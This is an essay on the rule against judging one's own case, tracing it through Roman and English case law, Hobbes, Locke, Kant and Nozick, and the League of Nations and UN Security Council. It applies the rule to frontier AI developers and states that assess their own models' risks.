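# The Rule Against Judging One's Own Case and International AI Risk Regimes

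## What does the rule against judging one's own case say?

The rule against judging one's own case is the legal principle that no one may decide a matter in which they are a party or have an interest. Lawyers usually cite it in Latin, as *nemo iudex in causa sua*. It bears on artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable AI models mostly decide for themselves how much risk is too much, test their own models and announce whether the results are acceptable. Governments that want their own companies to lead do something similar when they vouch for those companies abroad. Whether these arrangements break the rule depends on what it covers, which courts have worked out case by case.

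### Roman law and the English maxim

An early statement of the rule comes from Julian, a Roman jurist of the second century. He considered a lawsuit in which one of the litigants made the judge his heir. The judge had no stake in the case when it began, but the will gave him one. Julian thought the parties must go to another judge, because it is unjust for anyone to judge his own affair. His opinion survives in Book 5, title 1 of the Digest, the collection of jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533.

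The emperors Valens, Gratian and Valentinian made the idea general law in 376. Justinian's *Codex* preserves their decree that no one should be his own judge or lay down the law for himself (*neminem sibi esse iudicem vel ius sibi dicere debere*). In *The Enactments of Justinian*, Scott (1932) translates the second half as a ban on interpreting the law for oneself and dates the decree to 378.

In 530, Justinian added a remedy that let litigants reject a judge they suspected, without having to prove corruption, even if the emperor had appointed him. The parties then had to choose arbitrators. The litigant had to object before the case got under way, because Justinian did not want late objections to prolong lawsuits. Lawyers now call this recusal, which means the withdrawal or removal of a judge or other decision-maker from a matter because of an interest or an appearance of bias.

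English law reached the same principle more slowly. Yale (1974), in *Iudex in Propria Causa*, notes that the earliest English legal writers thought a judgment needed three separate persons, a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge, but medieval practice was looser. Kings granted lords and abbeys the right to hold their own courts, and some of those courts heard cases to which the lord was a party. When someone objected in 1293 that such a lord would be both party and judge, the answer was that the court was the judge. In 1457 Chief Justice Prisot defended one of these grants by arguing that the law presumes the lord will be fair, and that the king's court could take the case back if he was not. Family ties did not disqualify a judge either. Thomas More, as Lord Chancellor, heard a case involving his own son-in-law and decided against him, and his biographer told the story to More's credit.

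Sir Edward Coke, the leading English judge of the early seventeenth century, gave the maxim its English legal form, *aliquis non debet esse iudex in propria causa* ("no one ought to be a judge in his own cause"). In *Prohibitions del Roy*, Coke recounts how he denied James I's claim to decide cases in person. He famously answered that judging takes legal training, which the king lacked, but Yale points out that he also relied on the maxim. Hobbes and Locke later built the same idea into their accounts of why people need government.

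### Dr Bonham's Case

In 1518 Henry VIII chartered a College of Physicians in London, and Parliament later confirmed the charter. One clause barred anyone from practising medicine in or within seven miles of the city without the College's licence. The penalty was £5 for each month of practice, half to the king and half to the College. Another clause let the College elect four censors a year to oversee London's physicians and punish bad practice with fines and imprisonment. A statute under Mary I later required the city's gaolers to hold anyone the College committed to them, and split the fines equally between Crown and College.

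Thomas Bonham had a Cambridge doctorate in medicine but no licence from the College. According to Coke's report of *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610), the censors examined him in 1606, found his answers inadequate, fined him £5 and told him to stop practising until they judged him competent. He kept practising, and they fined him another £10 that autumn. In November he told them that they had no authority over university doctors. They sent him to prison, where he spent seven days, and he sued for false imprisonment.

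Coke was chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas. He and two colleagues found for Bonham, against other justices who relied on the charter's literal wording. They did so mainly because they interpreted the power to fine and imprison as part of the clause on bad practice. The censors had used that power to punish practice without a licence, for which the charter provided only the monthly penalty. Coke gave five reasons for keeping the two clauses apart, and the fourth was the rule against judging one's own case. The censors, he wrote, could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties". They acted as judges when they passed sentence and as ministers when they issued the summons, and they were parties because they received half of the forfeiture. The College's members also competed with Bonham for patients, though Coke did not include this in his argument.

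Coke then went further, claiming that the common law would sometimes treat an Act of Parliament as void when it was "against common right and reason, or repugnant, or impossible to be performed". One of his examples was an Act giving a lord the right to hear every case that arose in his manor. Even under such an Act, Coke said, the lord could not hear a case to which he was a party.

Many readers have taken this passage as the first time a judge claimed the power to strike down legislation. Yale reports that modern scholars tend to see it more modestly, as a strict reading of a statute that contradicted itself. Hobart, another chief justice of the period, did write that an Act making a man judge in his own case would be void in itself. The claim did not last in England. William Blackstone denied in the eighteenth century that any court could defeat a clear enactment, and English law has followed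 him. Parliament can therefore let someone with an interest in a case judge it if the statute says so clearly, but courts will not read such a power into vague words.

### From interest to appearance

The judges in Bonham's Case took a share of the fines. Later cases involved weaker connections between the judge and the outcome, and courts gradually stopped requiring proof that the connection had affected the decision.

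In the first of these cases, *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the judge owned shares in one of the parties. The Grand Junction Canal company had won an injunction against a landowner, William Dimes, from the Vice-Chancellor, a judge of the Court of Chancery. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, upheld it while owning shares in the company worth several thousand pounds. Dimes found out and appealed to the House of Lords, then the highest court, which set Cottenham's decision aside. Lord Campbell remarked that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced Cottenham in the slightest, but treated this as irrelevant. The maxim applied to a judge with an interest just as it applied to a judge who was a party. The original injunction still survived, because the Vice-Chancellor owned no shares and, though junior to the Lord Chancellor, did not depend on him. The House upheld that injunction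 on the merits.

*Dimes* is also the usual authority for the rule of necessity, the exception that lets an interested decision-maker act when no one else has the power to decide. An appeal to the House of Lords required the Lord Chancellor's signature on the formal record of the order. If Cottenham's shares had barred him from signing, the dispute could not have reached an independent court. The judges who advised the House concluded that his signature was valid because nobody else could give it.

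It is less clear how much further the exception goes. Cottenham's signature was a formality that made an appeal possible, and older English law made little allowance for a litigant who happened to be the only judge available. Yale cites a story that Chief Justice Holt told in 1698 about a mayor of Hereford. The town's charter made the mayor sole judge of its court, and he was taken into custody for hearing a claim to land that was in substance his own.

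*R v Sussex Justices* (1924) removed the need for the judge to have any stake in the case. Magistrates had tried a motorcyclist, McCarthy, for dangerous driving after a collision. When they retired to consider their verdict, their acting clerk went with them in case they wanted advice on the law. The clerk's firm of solicitors was representing the person suing McCarthy for damages over the same collision. The magistrates convicted McCarthy. They later swore that they had not consulted the clerk and that he had kept quiet about the case. The High Court accepted this but still quashed the conviction. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, explained that justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done".

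The House of Lords had to apply these principles to itself after police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, in London in 1998. Spain wanted to try him for torture and other crimes. The Law Lords held by three votes to two that he had no immunity from arrest. Amnesty International, the human rights organization, had intervened in the case to argue against immunity. Pinochet's lawyers then learned that Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, was an unpaid director and the chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled.

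In *Pinochet No 2* (1999), the House of Lords set aside its own decision, although Lord Hoffmann had no money at stake and nobody alleged that he was in fact biased. Lord Browne-Wilkinson reasoned that automatic disqualification should also cover a judge whose decision would promote a cause in which he was involved together with one of the parties. Critics have worried about how far this rule could extend, since many judges belong to organizations with causes. The case was unusual in that the organization Hoffmann was involved with had joined the proceedings.

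The test English courts now apply for apparent bias comes from *Porter v Magill* (2001). John Magill, an auditor, had investigated Westminster City Council. Its leader, Shirley Porter, had steered the sale of council homes towards marginal wards in the hope that buyers would vote Conservative. Magill announced his provisional findings at a press conference and later certified that Porter and others owed the council tens of millions of pounds. Porter objected that he had made up his mind in public and had acted as investigator, prosecutor and judge.

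Lord Hope asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer, having considered the facts, would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. Courts had previously asked whether they themselves saw a real danger of bias, so the new test replaced the judges' point of view with an outsider's. Porter still lost, because the House did not think the observer would infer a closed mind from the press conference, though it was a mistake. The House also thought the process was fair overall despite the auditor's several roles, because Porter had been able to take the whole matter to a court with full power to decide it afresh.

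### Party, interest and apparent bias

These cases involve three different objections, which people who invoke the maxim often fail to distinguish. The first is that the judge is a party, like the mayor of Hereford. The second is that the judge has an interest in the result without being a party, like Cottenham with his shares. The third is apparent bias, which exists when a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility of bias, whether or not there is any. All three objections could be made against the College of Physicians.

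The difference matters because a judge can answer only some of these objections with evidence of good conduct. Where the judge is a party or has a direct interest, the objector needs to prove only that fact. Neither Cottenham's integrity nor the likelihood that he had decided correctly was a defence. The Court of Appeal has since allowed an exception for interests too trivial to affect anyone. With apparent bias, the surrounding facts also matter. Lord Hope's imagined observer knows about the procedure, the decision-maker's professional duties and any safeguards, and may be reassured by them.

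A judge who sees the problem in time should step aside, or at least disclose it. A party who knows of the problem and says nothing will normally lose the right to complain. The King's Bench applied this rule as early as 1594. The plaintiff in that case had become mayor, and therefore a judge of the court, during the suit, but the King's Bench let the judgment stand because the defendant had not objected. If a party objects and the judge hears the case anyway, a higher court can set the decision aside and send the case to someone else.

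English judges once thought that an interested judge did no harm if he sat with others. In 1607 they let stand a judgment of the Newcastle court in favour of the town's own mayor, because he had not given it alone. But *Pinochet No 2* set aside a decision by five judges because one of them had a link to Amnesty. A decision can be set aside without being wrong. A new panel of seven reheard Pinochet's case in 1999, and most of them agreed that Spain could seek his extradition, though on far fewer charges.

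The rule can bind licensing bodies, auditors and ministers as well as judges. In 1932, a British government committee on ministers' powers, under Lord Donoughmore, called it "the first and most fundamental principle of natural justice". Natural justice is the English term for the minimum standard of fair procedure legally expected of those who exercise public power.

### Terms for frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate software. Before releasing a model, the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. Testers might measure whether the model helps a novice plan the production of a dangerous pathogen or can break into a computer network without human help.

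A test result has to be compared with a standard. One such standard is a risk threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a developer or state says it will require stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers publish their thresholds, the tests they plan to run and the responses they promise in a policy called a safety framework. In self-assessment, a developer or state applies a standard to itself and reports the result.

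Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. It tests a new model, concludes that the model can't do this, and puts it on sale. The company wrote the standard, ran the test, interpreted the result and profits from the conclusion, much as the College's censors summoned Bonham, sentenced him and took a share for the College. The comparison is imperfect because the censors held legal power over another man, who could sue them for abusing it. A developer judges its own product, and the people a mistake would harm have no part in the decision.

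## Why did Hobbes and Locke reject judging one's own case, and does their argument hold between states?

The English courts developed the rule in a country with enough judges that others could hear the appeal when Lord Cottenham's shares disqualified him. The seventeenth-century English philosophers Thomas Hobbes and John Locke asked why people should give up judging for themselves at all. Both began with people who live under no common authority, which philosophers call the state of nature, and both observed that independent rulers live in that condition with one another. Their arguments therefore seem to count against a government vouching to the rest of the world for its own companies' AI models. Hobbes, however, thought that rulers could manage without a common judge far better than ordinary people could.

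### Hobbes on why disputes need a third person

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after nearly a decade of civil war in England. In chapter 5 he compares reasoning to adding up accounts. Even experienced accountants make mistakes, and a total does not become correct because many people approve it. When two people reach different totals, they have to accept an arbitrator's reasoning as right reason, or they will come to blows or leave the matter undecided. Hobbes objects to people who demand that reason decide but mean their own reason. He compares them to a card player who treats the suit he holds most of as trumps after the trump suit has already been set.

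Chapter 15 makes this into a set of duties. Hobbes calls them laws of nature, meaning rules that anyone who wants to live in peace can work out by reasoning. The sixteenth tells people in a dispute to submit to an arbitrator. The seventeenth adds that "no man is a fit Arbitrator in his own cause", and the eighteenth excludes anyone who would gain profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory. Such a person has taken a bribe, Hobbes says, even if he could not avoid taking it. The argument runs as follows:

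1. Even people who want to keep the peace will disagree about what someone did and whether it broke the rules.
2. Nature provides no infallible reasoner to settle the disagreement.
3. The parties must therefore accept someone's judgment, or else fight or stay deadlocked.
4. Neither party can be that someone. People presumably act for their own benefit, and if one party may judge, the other has an equal claim to do so, which restarts the dispute.

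Conclusion: people who want peace must submit their disputes to an arbitrator who is not a party and gains nothing from either side's victory.

In his earlier book *De Cive*, Hobbes says that an arbitrator deciding a question of fact should trust both parties equally, which in practice means believing neither, since they contradict each other. If no clear physical signs settle the matter, he must rely on witnesses who favour neither side. He must also make no agreement with either party about how he will decide.

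In *De Cive*, Hobbes also argues that each person in the state of nature must judge for himself what his own survival requires. If someone objects that I am a poor judge of my own danger, he is judging my affairs, and since we are equals I may judge his in return, including his opinion about my danger. This argument is consistent with Hobbes's rule against judging one's own case because the two apply at different stages. People may judge for themselves while nobody has authority over them, but they have to give that up to live in peace.

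### Why Hobbes exempted the sovereign

Hobbes did not apply the rule to the sovereign, the person or assembly that holds supreme power in a state. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, he imagines people founding a state by agreeing with one another to obey a ruler. The ruler makes no promise in return, so he has none to break. If some subjects claimed that he had broken one and others denied it, nobody would have the authority to decide between them, and they would fight again. Hobbes adds that the subjects have authorized everything the ruler does, so they cannot accuse him of wronging them. In his view, the ruler also decides for himself what peace and defence require, because whoever has the right to an end has the right to the means.

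Later in the book, Hobbes argues that a judge with power over the sovereign would be the real sovereign, and would need another judge above him, and so on without end. He still allows subjects to sue the sovereign over a debt under an existing law, but the sovereign appoints the judges.

Hobbes knew that this left people exposed to a ruler's appetites. He replied that the worst a government does to its people is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. He also thought self-interest would restrain the ruler, who gains nothing by weakening the subjects on whom his strength depends.

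### Locke's reply

Locke gave more weight to partiality. In *The Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), he holds that everyone in the state of nature has the right to punish breaches of natural law. Nobody there has authority over anybody else, so if one person may punish an offender, everyone may. He then raises the objection that people will go easy on themselves and their friends, and that anger will make them punish others too harshly. He grants this, remarking that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly be just enough to condemn himself for it. In section 125 he adds that people also take too little trouble over cases that are not their own, a failing that has nothing to do with self-interest.

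1. Without government, people judge and punish wrongs themselves, including in their own disputes.
2. They excuse themselves, punish their enemies too harshly and neglect wrongs done to strangers.
3. Nobody's life, liberty or property is therefore secure.
4. A known and impartial judge with authority over both sides would correct this.

Conclusion: people have good reason to give up private judgment to a community that provides such a judge.

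In section 87, the community then becomes the "umpire" and applies the same standing rules to everyone, while people remain in the state of nature if they have no common authority on earth to appeal to.

Up to this point Hobbes could have agreed with most of it. Locke then asks about the ruler. Absolute monarchs, Locke reminds his readers, "are but men", and whatever makes ordinary people bad judges in their own cases affects kings as well. Sections 90 to 93 develop this into a second argument:

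1. The purpose of government is to cure the troubles that come from people judging their own cases.
2. The cure is an authority to which anyone who suffers an injury can appeal.
3. Nobody can appeal against an absolute ruler.

Locke concludes that an absolute ruler is still in the state of nature with his subjects and judges his own case in any dispute with them.

Locke thought the subjects of an absolute monarch were worse off than people with no government, who can at least judge for themselves and resist. An absolute monarchy may well have fair courts for disputes between subjects, but Locke compared this to a farmer who, for his own profit, stops his animals from hurting each other. He thought it absurd that people would guard against each other, whom he likened to polecats and foxes, and then think themselves safe with a monarch, whom he likened to a lion.

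Hobbes's regress is still a problem for Locke, because if the ruler must answer to someone, that person must answer to someone else, and so on. In sections 240 to 243 of the Second Treatise, Locke says that the people judge whether a ruler has betrayed their trust, just as anyone who appoints a deputy may judge how the deputy has performed. But the people are as much a party to that dispute as the ruler is. If the ruler refuses their judgment, Locke allows only an "appeal to Heaven", meaning armed resistance. Hobbes would have called this the war he was trying to prevent.

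The regress shows that some decision has to be final, but not that whoever makes it must also be free to judge his own conduct. In *Pinochet No 2* the House of Lords had no court above it, yet it could set aside its own decision by having different judges hear the objection to Lord Hoffmann. That only works where an institution has several members and some of them have no stake, so it helps less when the whole institution is a party.

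### Bias, equal standing and peace

Hobbes gives three reasons in his seventeenth law against judging one's own case. The first is bias, since people favour themselves and so are likely to judge wrongly. The second is equal standing, since even if one party were perfectly fair, the other would have an equal claim to judge. The third is peace, since the quarrel continues and may turn violent as long as both claim to judge. Each reason calls for a different kind of answer.

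The bias ground is a claim about how people behave, and psychologists have since tested it in experiments. James Madison also relied on it when he worried about legislators voting on laws in which they had an interest. Someone accused of bias can try to answer with a good record or by publishing the evidence for others to check. The peace ground is also partly a matter of fact, since two friendly neighbours might disagree about a boundary for years without fighting.

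The argument from equal standing does not depend on how well anyone judges, and Immanuel Kant states it most clearly. *The Science of Right* (1797), the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, says that people who cannot avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature and enter a condition with public law. He does not base this on experience of human violence. In section 44 he supposes that people are as good-natured and law-abiding as anyone could wish. Without a public authority, each would still have the right to do what seemed right to him, whatever others thought. If two people disagreed about their rights, no judge would be competent to give a verdict that bound them both. Kant says such a condition need not be one of injustice, but it lacks justice, because one person's opinion about what he owes would settle what the other could claim.

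On Kant's view, even an honest and accurate judge in his own case does wrong, because he treats his judgment as binding on someone who has as much right to judge as he does. This is the hardest of the three arguments for a self-assessor to answer. No evidence about the quality of the assessment can answer it; only the other party's consent, or a public authority over both, would.

### Nozick's dominant protective association

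In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick examined what happens when one party is much stronger than the rest. He begins with Locke's state of nature and imagines people hiring protective associations, firms that defend their clients and settle their disputes. One association, or an alliance of them, comes to dominate each territory, but some people stay outside it and want to enforce their own rights, including against its clients.

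In chapter 5, Nozick asks by what right the association could stop them. He holds that everyone may resist a procedure for deciding guilt that is unreliable or unfair. The association may therefore examine any procedure an outsider wants to use against one of its clients, and punish him for using one it finds defective. It also judges its own procedures, finds them reliable and fair, and allows nobody to resist them. Outsiders have the same right to judge procedures, including the association's, but they can't enforce their conclusions.

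Nozick writes that the association claims no special right, only the right everyone has to act against procedures that really are defective. But he acknowledges that it acts on its own belief about which procedures are defective, and that its strength lets it impose that belief on others. He thought that if it stops outsiders from enforcing their own rights, it must compensate them for the disadvantage, and that the cheapest way to do so is usually to protect them as well.

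This account explains how a party might become everyone's judge without anyone choosing it, but it gives no reason to trust that judge. An association that judges its own procedures reliable may be as biased as any other party, and its strength does not give its opinion a higher standing than an outsider's. The strongest argument for the association is that it may keep the peace, since outsiders who can't win may not fight. Hobbes might have accepted that, but Locke would have asked where its clients and the outsiders could appeal.

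### From persons to states

Hobbes and Locke both extended the argument to states. Hobbes says at the end of chapter 30 of *Leviathan* that the law of nations is the same as the law of nature, and that every sovereign has the same right to secure his people's safety as an individual has to secure his own body. He adds that the only court that can hold sovereigns to their duties is their own conscience. Locke answers those who doubt that a state of nature ever existed by pointing out that all the world's rulers are in one.

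Locke says that agreements bind the people who make them but do not by themselves end the state of nature. In his example, a Swiss and a Native American who strike a bargain in the woods of America must keep their word, but still have no judge over them. By the same reasoning, a treaty on AI safety would bind the two governments that signed it, but each would remain the judge of its own compliance unless the treaty also appointed someone else to decide.

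Hobbes did not conclude that sovereigns need a ruler above them. In chapter 13 he describes kings in the "posture of Gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. He calls this a posture of war, but says it protects their subjects' industry and so does not produce the misery of individuals living without a ruler. People behind a guarded frontier can plant crops, trade and build, which individuals without a government cannot do safely because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with help.

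Hobbes's reason for accepting anarchy among states depends on two facts about the threats of his day: frontier defenses could stop many foreign armies, and a small state could not easily destroy a large one. Neither fact holds for every risk. If an AI model helps someone release a pathogen, or breaks into the computers that run a power grid, the harm can bypass frontier defenses. A government that can't keep such harm out no longer gives its people the security Hobbes relied on. A strong state may also be as exposed as a weak one, which brings back the equality of danger that drove individuals to seek a common judge.

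Another reason Hobbes trusted a ruler to judge for his subjects was that the ruler's strength comes from their vigour. This reassurance does not extend to foreigners either, because a ruler's strength does not depend in the same way on the people of another country and may even grow as they weaken.

How much states need a judge depends on how bad the harm could be. If the worst that could happen is a day without online banking, Hobbes's comparison holds and states can live with their disagreements, but they can't if the worst is a pandemic. So when governments dispute how dangerous a model is, they are also disputing whether they need a judge, and a government with a stake in the answer has reason to decide both questions in its own favour.

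Kant argued that neither individuals nor states are secure without public law. But he did not favor a world government, because he thought it could not govern so large a territory. He instead proposed a congress that states could leave. They could bring their disputes to it, but it could not force them to accept the outcome.

### When state A declares a model safe

None of these philosophers wrote about machines, so applying their arguments to AI is an inference. In a simple example, a company in state A builds a model that A's government tests and declares safe. If the model fails, most of the damage will fall on state B, which has no part in the testing.

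Suppose, using invented figures, that the model is worth $10 billion to A and nothing to B, and that a failure would cost A $300 billion and B $1,200 billion. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent, A's expected loss is $3 billion and B's is $12 billion.

A will release the model because it expects a net gain of $7 billion, even if its estimate of the risk is completely honest. The two states together expect to lose $5 billion. From their joint point of view, A is wrong about how much risk is acceptable, and better testing would not correct that.

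Bias can make matters worse. If the true chance of failure is 4 per cent, A's own expected loss is $12 billion, which exceeds its $10 billion gain, so it should hold the model back for its own sake. But a government eager for that gain may persuade itself that the chance is 1 per cent and release the model anyway. In that case, better testing by someone without a stake would help A as well as B.

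Letting B decide would be no better. Suppose the chance of failure is only 0.1 per cent. The two states' combined expected loss is then $1.5 billion, well below the benefit, but B still has reason to refuse, because it bears $1.2 billion of that loss and receives none of the gain. B may also have companies that want A's model kept off the market. Hobbes's claim that admitting one party as judge means admitting the other therefore fits the example closely, because A says the model is safe, B says it is dangerous, and neither has a reason to defer.

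Under Hobbes's argument in *De Cive*, if A may judge what its own security requires, so may B, and B may judge that A's model is a danger to it. A's declaration does not bind B. B might impose sanctions, resort to sabotage, or rush to build its own model with less testing. Whether it does depends on how frightened it is and what resources it has, so the peace ground may be weak between close allies. The equal-standing ground applies to allies too, because A has decided how much danger B's people must live with, and they never gave it that authority.

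If A is much stronger than B, the dispute may end as Nozick describes, with A dismissing B's tests as unreliable, accepting its own and releasing the model. Applied to states, Nozick's principle would at least require A to compensate B for giving up protective measures, perhaps by helping to defend the systems most at risk.

The states could try to resolve this deadlock by bargaining instead of turning to a judge. At a 0.1 per cent chance of failure, A could pay B $2 billion and both would expect to come out ahead. Hobbes therefore goes too far in *De Cive* when he says that no remedy except a third person's judgment is possible. But the bargain depends on both sides accepting the 0.1 per cent figure, which A has a reason to understate and B has a reason to overstate. They might therefore still need Hobbes's impartial witness to establish what the risk is, but not a judge to decide what risk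 is acceptable.

These arguments don't establish who that witness or judge should be. Hobbes's eighteenth law excludes anyone who gains from either side's victory. In AI, that could exclude most of the people who understand the technology, because many work for companies and others work for governments that want to lead in AI. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has argued that impartiality can require sacrificing too much expertise and too much of other goods.

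It also does not follow that any common judge is better than none. Suppose A and B create an international agency staffed by A's officials. B used to be free to reject A's verdict and protect itself, but now it has promised to accept the same verdict when the agency issues it. By Locke's reasoning, B is worse off than before. Hobbes accepted a biased sovereign because only a sovereign could end the fighting, but an agency with no power to enforce its decisions can't do that. B would have a biased judge and would still have to defend itself.

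## Does the rule bind states and international organizations?

In 1923 Turkey agreed to send a border dispute with Britain to the Council of the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, where Britain had a permanent seat. Two years later an international court advised that neither country's vote should count, and its opinion is still the usual starting point for applying the rule to states. States later wrote a similar provision into the UN Charter but have mostly ignored it.

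### The Mosul opinion

After the First World War, Britain administered Iraq on behalf of the League of Nations. Britain claimed the former Ottoman province of Mosul for Iraq, but Turkey wanted to keep it. The Treaty of Lausanne gave the two governments nine months to agree on a frontier. If they failed, the dispute would go to the League's Council.

The Council consisted of government representatives and normally had to decide unanimously. Turkey was not yet a member of the League, but it sat with the Council for this dispute. In September 1924 both governments promised to accept the Council's decision. A year later, after a commission of enquiry had reported, Turkey's representative argued that the Council could only help the parties find a solution they both accepted. The Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, whether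 its decision would bind the parties, whether the decision had to be unanimous, and whether Britain and Turkey could vote.

The Court's registry summarized the answer, and the United Nations' *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders* (2012) reprints the summary. The reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. The treaty was meant to fix a frontier, and if the parties could not agree on one, only a third party's decision could do so. The Council's decision must therefore be binding.
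2. The Council kept its own constitution when it took on a dispute under another treaty, so it still had to be unanimous.
3. Several clauses of the League's Covenant left out the votes of the disputing parties when determining whether the Council was unanimous.
4. Counting those votes here would give each party a veto, which would defeat the purpose of sending the dispute to the Council.

Conclusion: Britain and Turkey could join the discussion and even vote, but their votes would not count towards unanimity.

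The Court also cited the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit". Its remedy was milder than recusal because the parties stayed in the room and could try to persuade the other members, who all had to agree.

Turkey's representative, Munir Bey, objected when the opinion came before the Council in December 1925. He argued that the Council could adopt it only by a unanimous vote that included the parties, which would have let Turkey block the finding that it had no veto. He also relied on how Turkey's parliament had interpreted the treaty when ratifying it. The Spectator (1925) reported another of his objections, that the Council's members were diplomats and politicians who should represent their own countries' interests rather than judge others. The Council overruled him, adopted the opinion without counting his vote, and fixed the frontier eight days later. Turkey accepted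 the line, with small changes, in a treaty with Britain and Iraq the following June.

Munir Bey had some grounds for complaint. Lord Curzon, who negotiated for Britain at Lausanne, had told the Turks that the parties would be able to vote, which The Spectator called "an unfortunate slip". The international lawyer Valentin Jeutner argues in *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ’s interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019) that the Court ignored this history and misapplied the maxim. He says the maxim protects the impartiality of judges, and the Council was a political body. If the maxim also applied to politics, he argues, nobody affected by a measure could vote on it. Even Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer who admired the opinion, called it a "bold piece of judicial legislation".

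Jeutner is right that the rule cannot disqualify everyone with a stake in a political vote, because a parliament could then never set a tax. But on the Court's reading of the treaty, Britain and Turkey had asked the Council to settle a dispute between them, which is much closer to judging than to ordinary politics. It is harder to say whether Turkey had really agreed to that. The Court used the rule to work out how an agreed decision-maker should vote, and did not claim that the rule could force a state to accept one.

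### A principle without a judge

The law that the International Court of Justice applies under Article 38 of its Statute includes treaties, custom and "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations", an old-fashioned phrase for rules that most national legal systems share. Judges can apply such a principle to a state that never signed a treaty containing it. *Towards a nemo judex in parte sua Critique* (Chigara, 2018) and *El principio Nemo iudex in causa sua ante los tribunales internacionales* (Georgieva, 2015) both count the rule against judging one's own case among these principles.

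A general principle can govern how a judge behaves, but it does not ensure that there is a judge to hear a dispute. Georgieva notes that for most of its history international law had few impartial courts or none. More than fifty international bodies now have judicial or nearly judicial functions, most of them created since the 1990s. They can generally hear only disputes that states have agreed to let them hear. At the International Court of Justice, a state can consent to a single case, to cases under a particular treaty, or in advance to legal disputes in general. Fewer than half of the UN's members have given general consent, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council whose consent is in force.

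The lawyer Leo Gross wrote in *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation* (1953) that each state has to interpret its own obligations where no authority can declare what the law requires. He called this auto-interpretation and insisted that it was different from a decision. A state may say what it thinks a treaty means, but its opinion is neither final nor binding on anyone else.

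On this view, a government does not break the rule by interpreting its own treaty duties, because everyone who tries to obey a law must first decide what it requires. The government becomes a judge in its own case when it treats its interpretation as binding on the other side, as Munir Bey did with his parliament's reading of the Lausanne treaty. This distinction is clear in law but can disappear in practice when a state is as dominant as Nozick's protective association.

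### The Security Council's duty to abstain

The UN Security Council has fifteen members and needs nine votes to act. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and each can veto any decision that is not procedural. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter creates this veto but limits it by providing that, in certain decisions, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting".

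Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), by an independent organization that follows the Council's work, sets out four conditions for this duty:

- The decision is not procedural.
- It falls under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, or under Article 52(3), which covers settling local disputes through regional bodies.
- There is a dispute.
- The Council member is a party to it.

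The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, which lets the Council impose sanctions or authorize force. A permanent member therefore may not block a recommendation that it negotiate with its neighbour, but it may block sanctions against itself for invading that neighbour, even though it has more at stake in the second vote.

The great powers insisted on this at the San Francisco conference that drafted the Charter in 1945. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts their argument that they could not be expected to take on the duty of keeping the peace through decisions they had not agreed to. Tom Connally, a US senator, warned the smaller states that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and tore up his own copy of the draft. The great powers had a practical argument, since enforcement might well need their armies, but it does not explain why they should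 also be able to block enforcement against themselves.

Even the narrow duty that survived soon fell out of use. According to the UN's record of the Council's practice, members complied eight times between 1946 and 1951 (India four times, Britain three times and Egypt once). The best example is the dispute between India and Pakistan, in which each country abstained while it had a seat. The scholar Enrico Milano found sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. In 1960 Argentina declined to vote on its complaint that Israel had taken the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory, citing Article 27(3). Britain did not take part in a vote on Southern Rhodesia in 1980, when it was administering the territory, but did not mention the article.

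A party without a veto does little harm by voting, because it can't defeat a draft that has nine votes, but a permanent member can. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that denied any validity to the referendum it was backing in Crimea, and no Council member raised the duty to abstain when explaining its vote. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have kept quiet so that nobody would question their own votes later. Russia vetoed two more drafts on Ukraine in 2022, including one deploring its invasion, and two amendments in February 2025. Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* describes the duty in recent decades as "obligatory in theory but voluntary in practice".

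A rule can lapse if states ignore it for long enough. In *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, Kato (2025) argues that the abstention rule has not lapsed, because enough governments have objected to violations that their silence on other occasions can't amount to an agreement to end it. Kato also answers the objection that the duty to abstain covers only a "dispute", while the Council often discusses what it calls a "situation". A situation can contain a dispute, Kato replies, so the label does not remove the duty. To the objection that nobody knows who counts as a party, Kato responds that the text of a draft resolution could settle this.

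Kato's proposal would make the duty easier to apply, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the draft. A group of states could describe a quarrel in a way that makes an opponent a party but leaves out an ally supplying weapons. Somebody would still have to rule on the opponent's objection. In February 1946 the Council's president ruled that France and Britain had a dispute with Syria and Lebanon. France and Britain objected to the ruling, then abstained while denying that this settled whether a dispute existed. If they had voted, the Council would have faced Munir Bey's puzzle again and had to decide whether a party could vote on whether it was a party.

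Calls to revive the duty have grown since 2022. In the Pact for the Future, a 2024 declaration on international cooperation, UN members called for full adherence to the Charter, including Article 27(3). At a Council debate in November 2025, nine countries, none of them Council members, asked for the same thing, some on behalf of larger groups. Liechtenstein's ambassador then told the Council that the duty is binding and that a state seen to act as "judge in its own case" could harm the chances of a settlement (Wenaweser 2026, in *Maintenance of International Peace and Security*).

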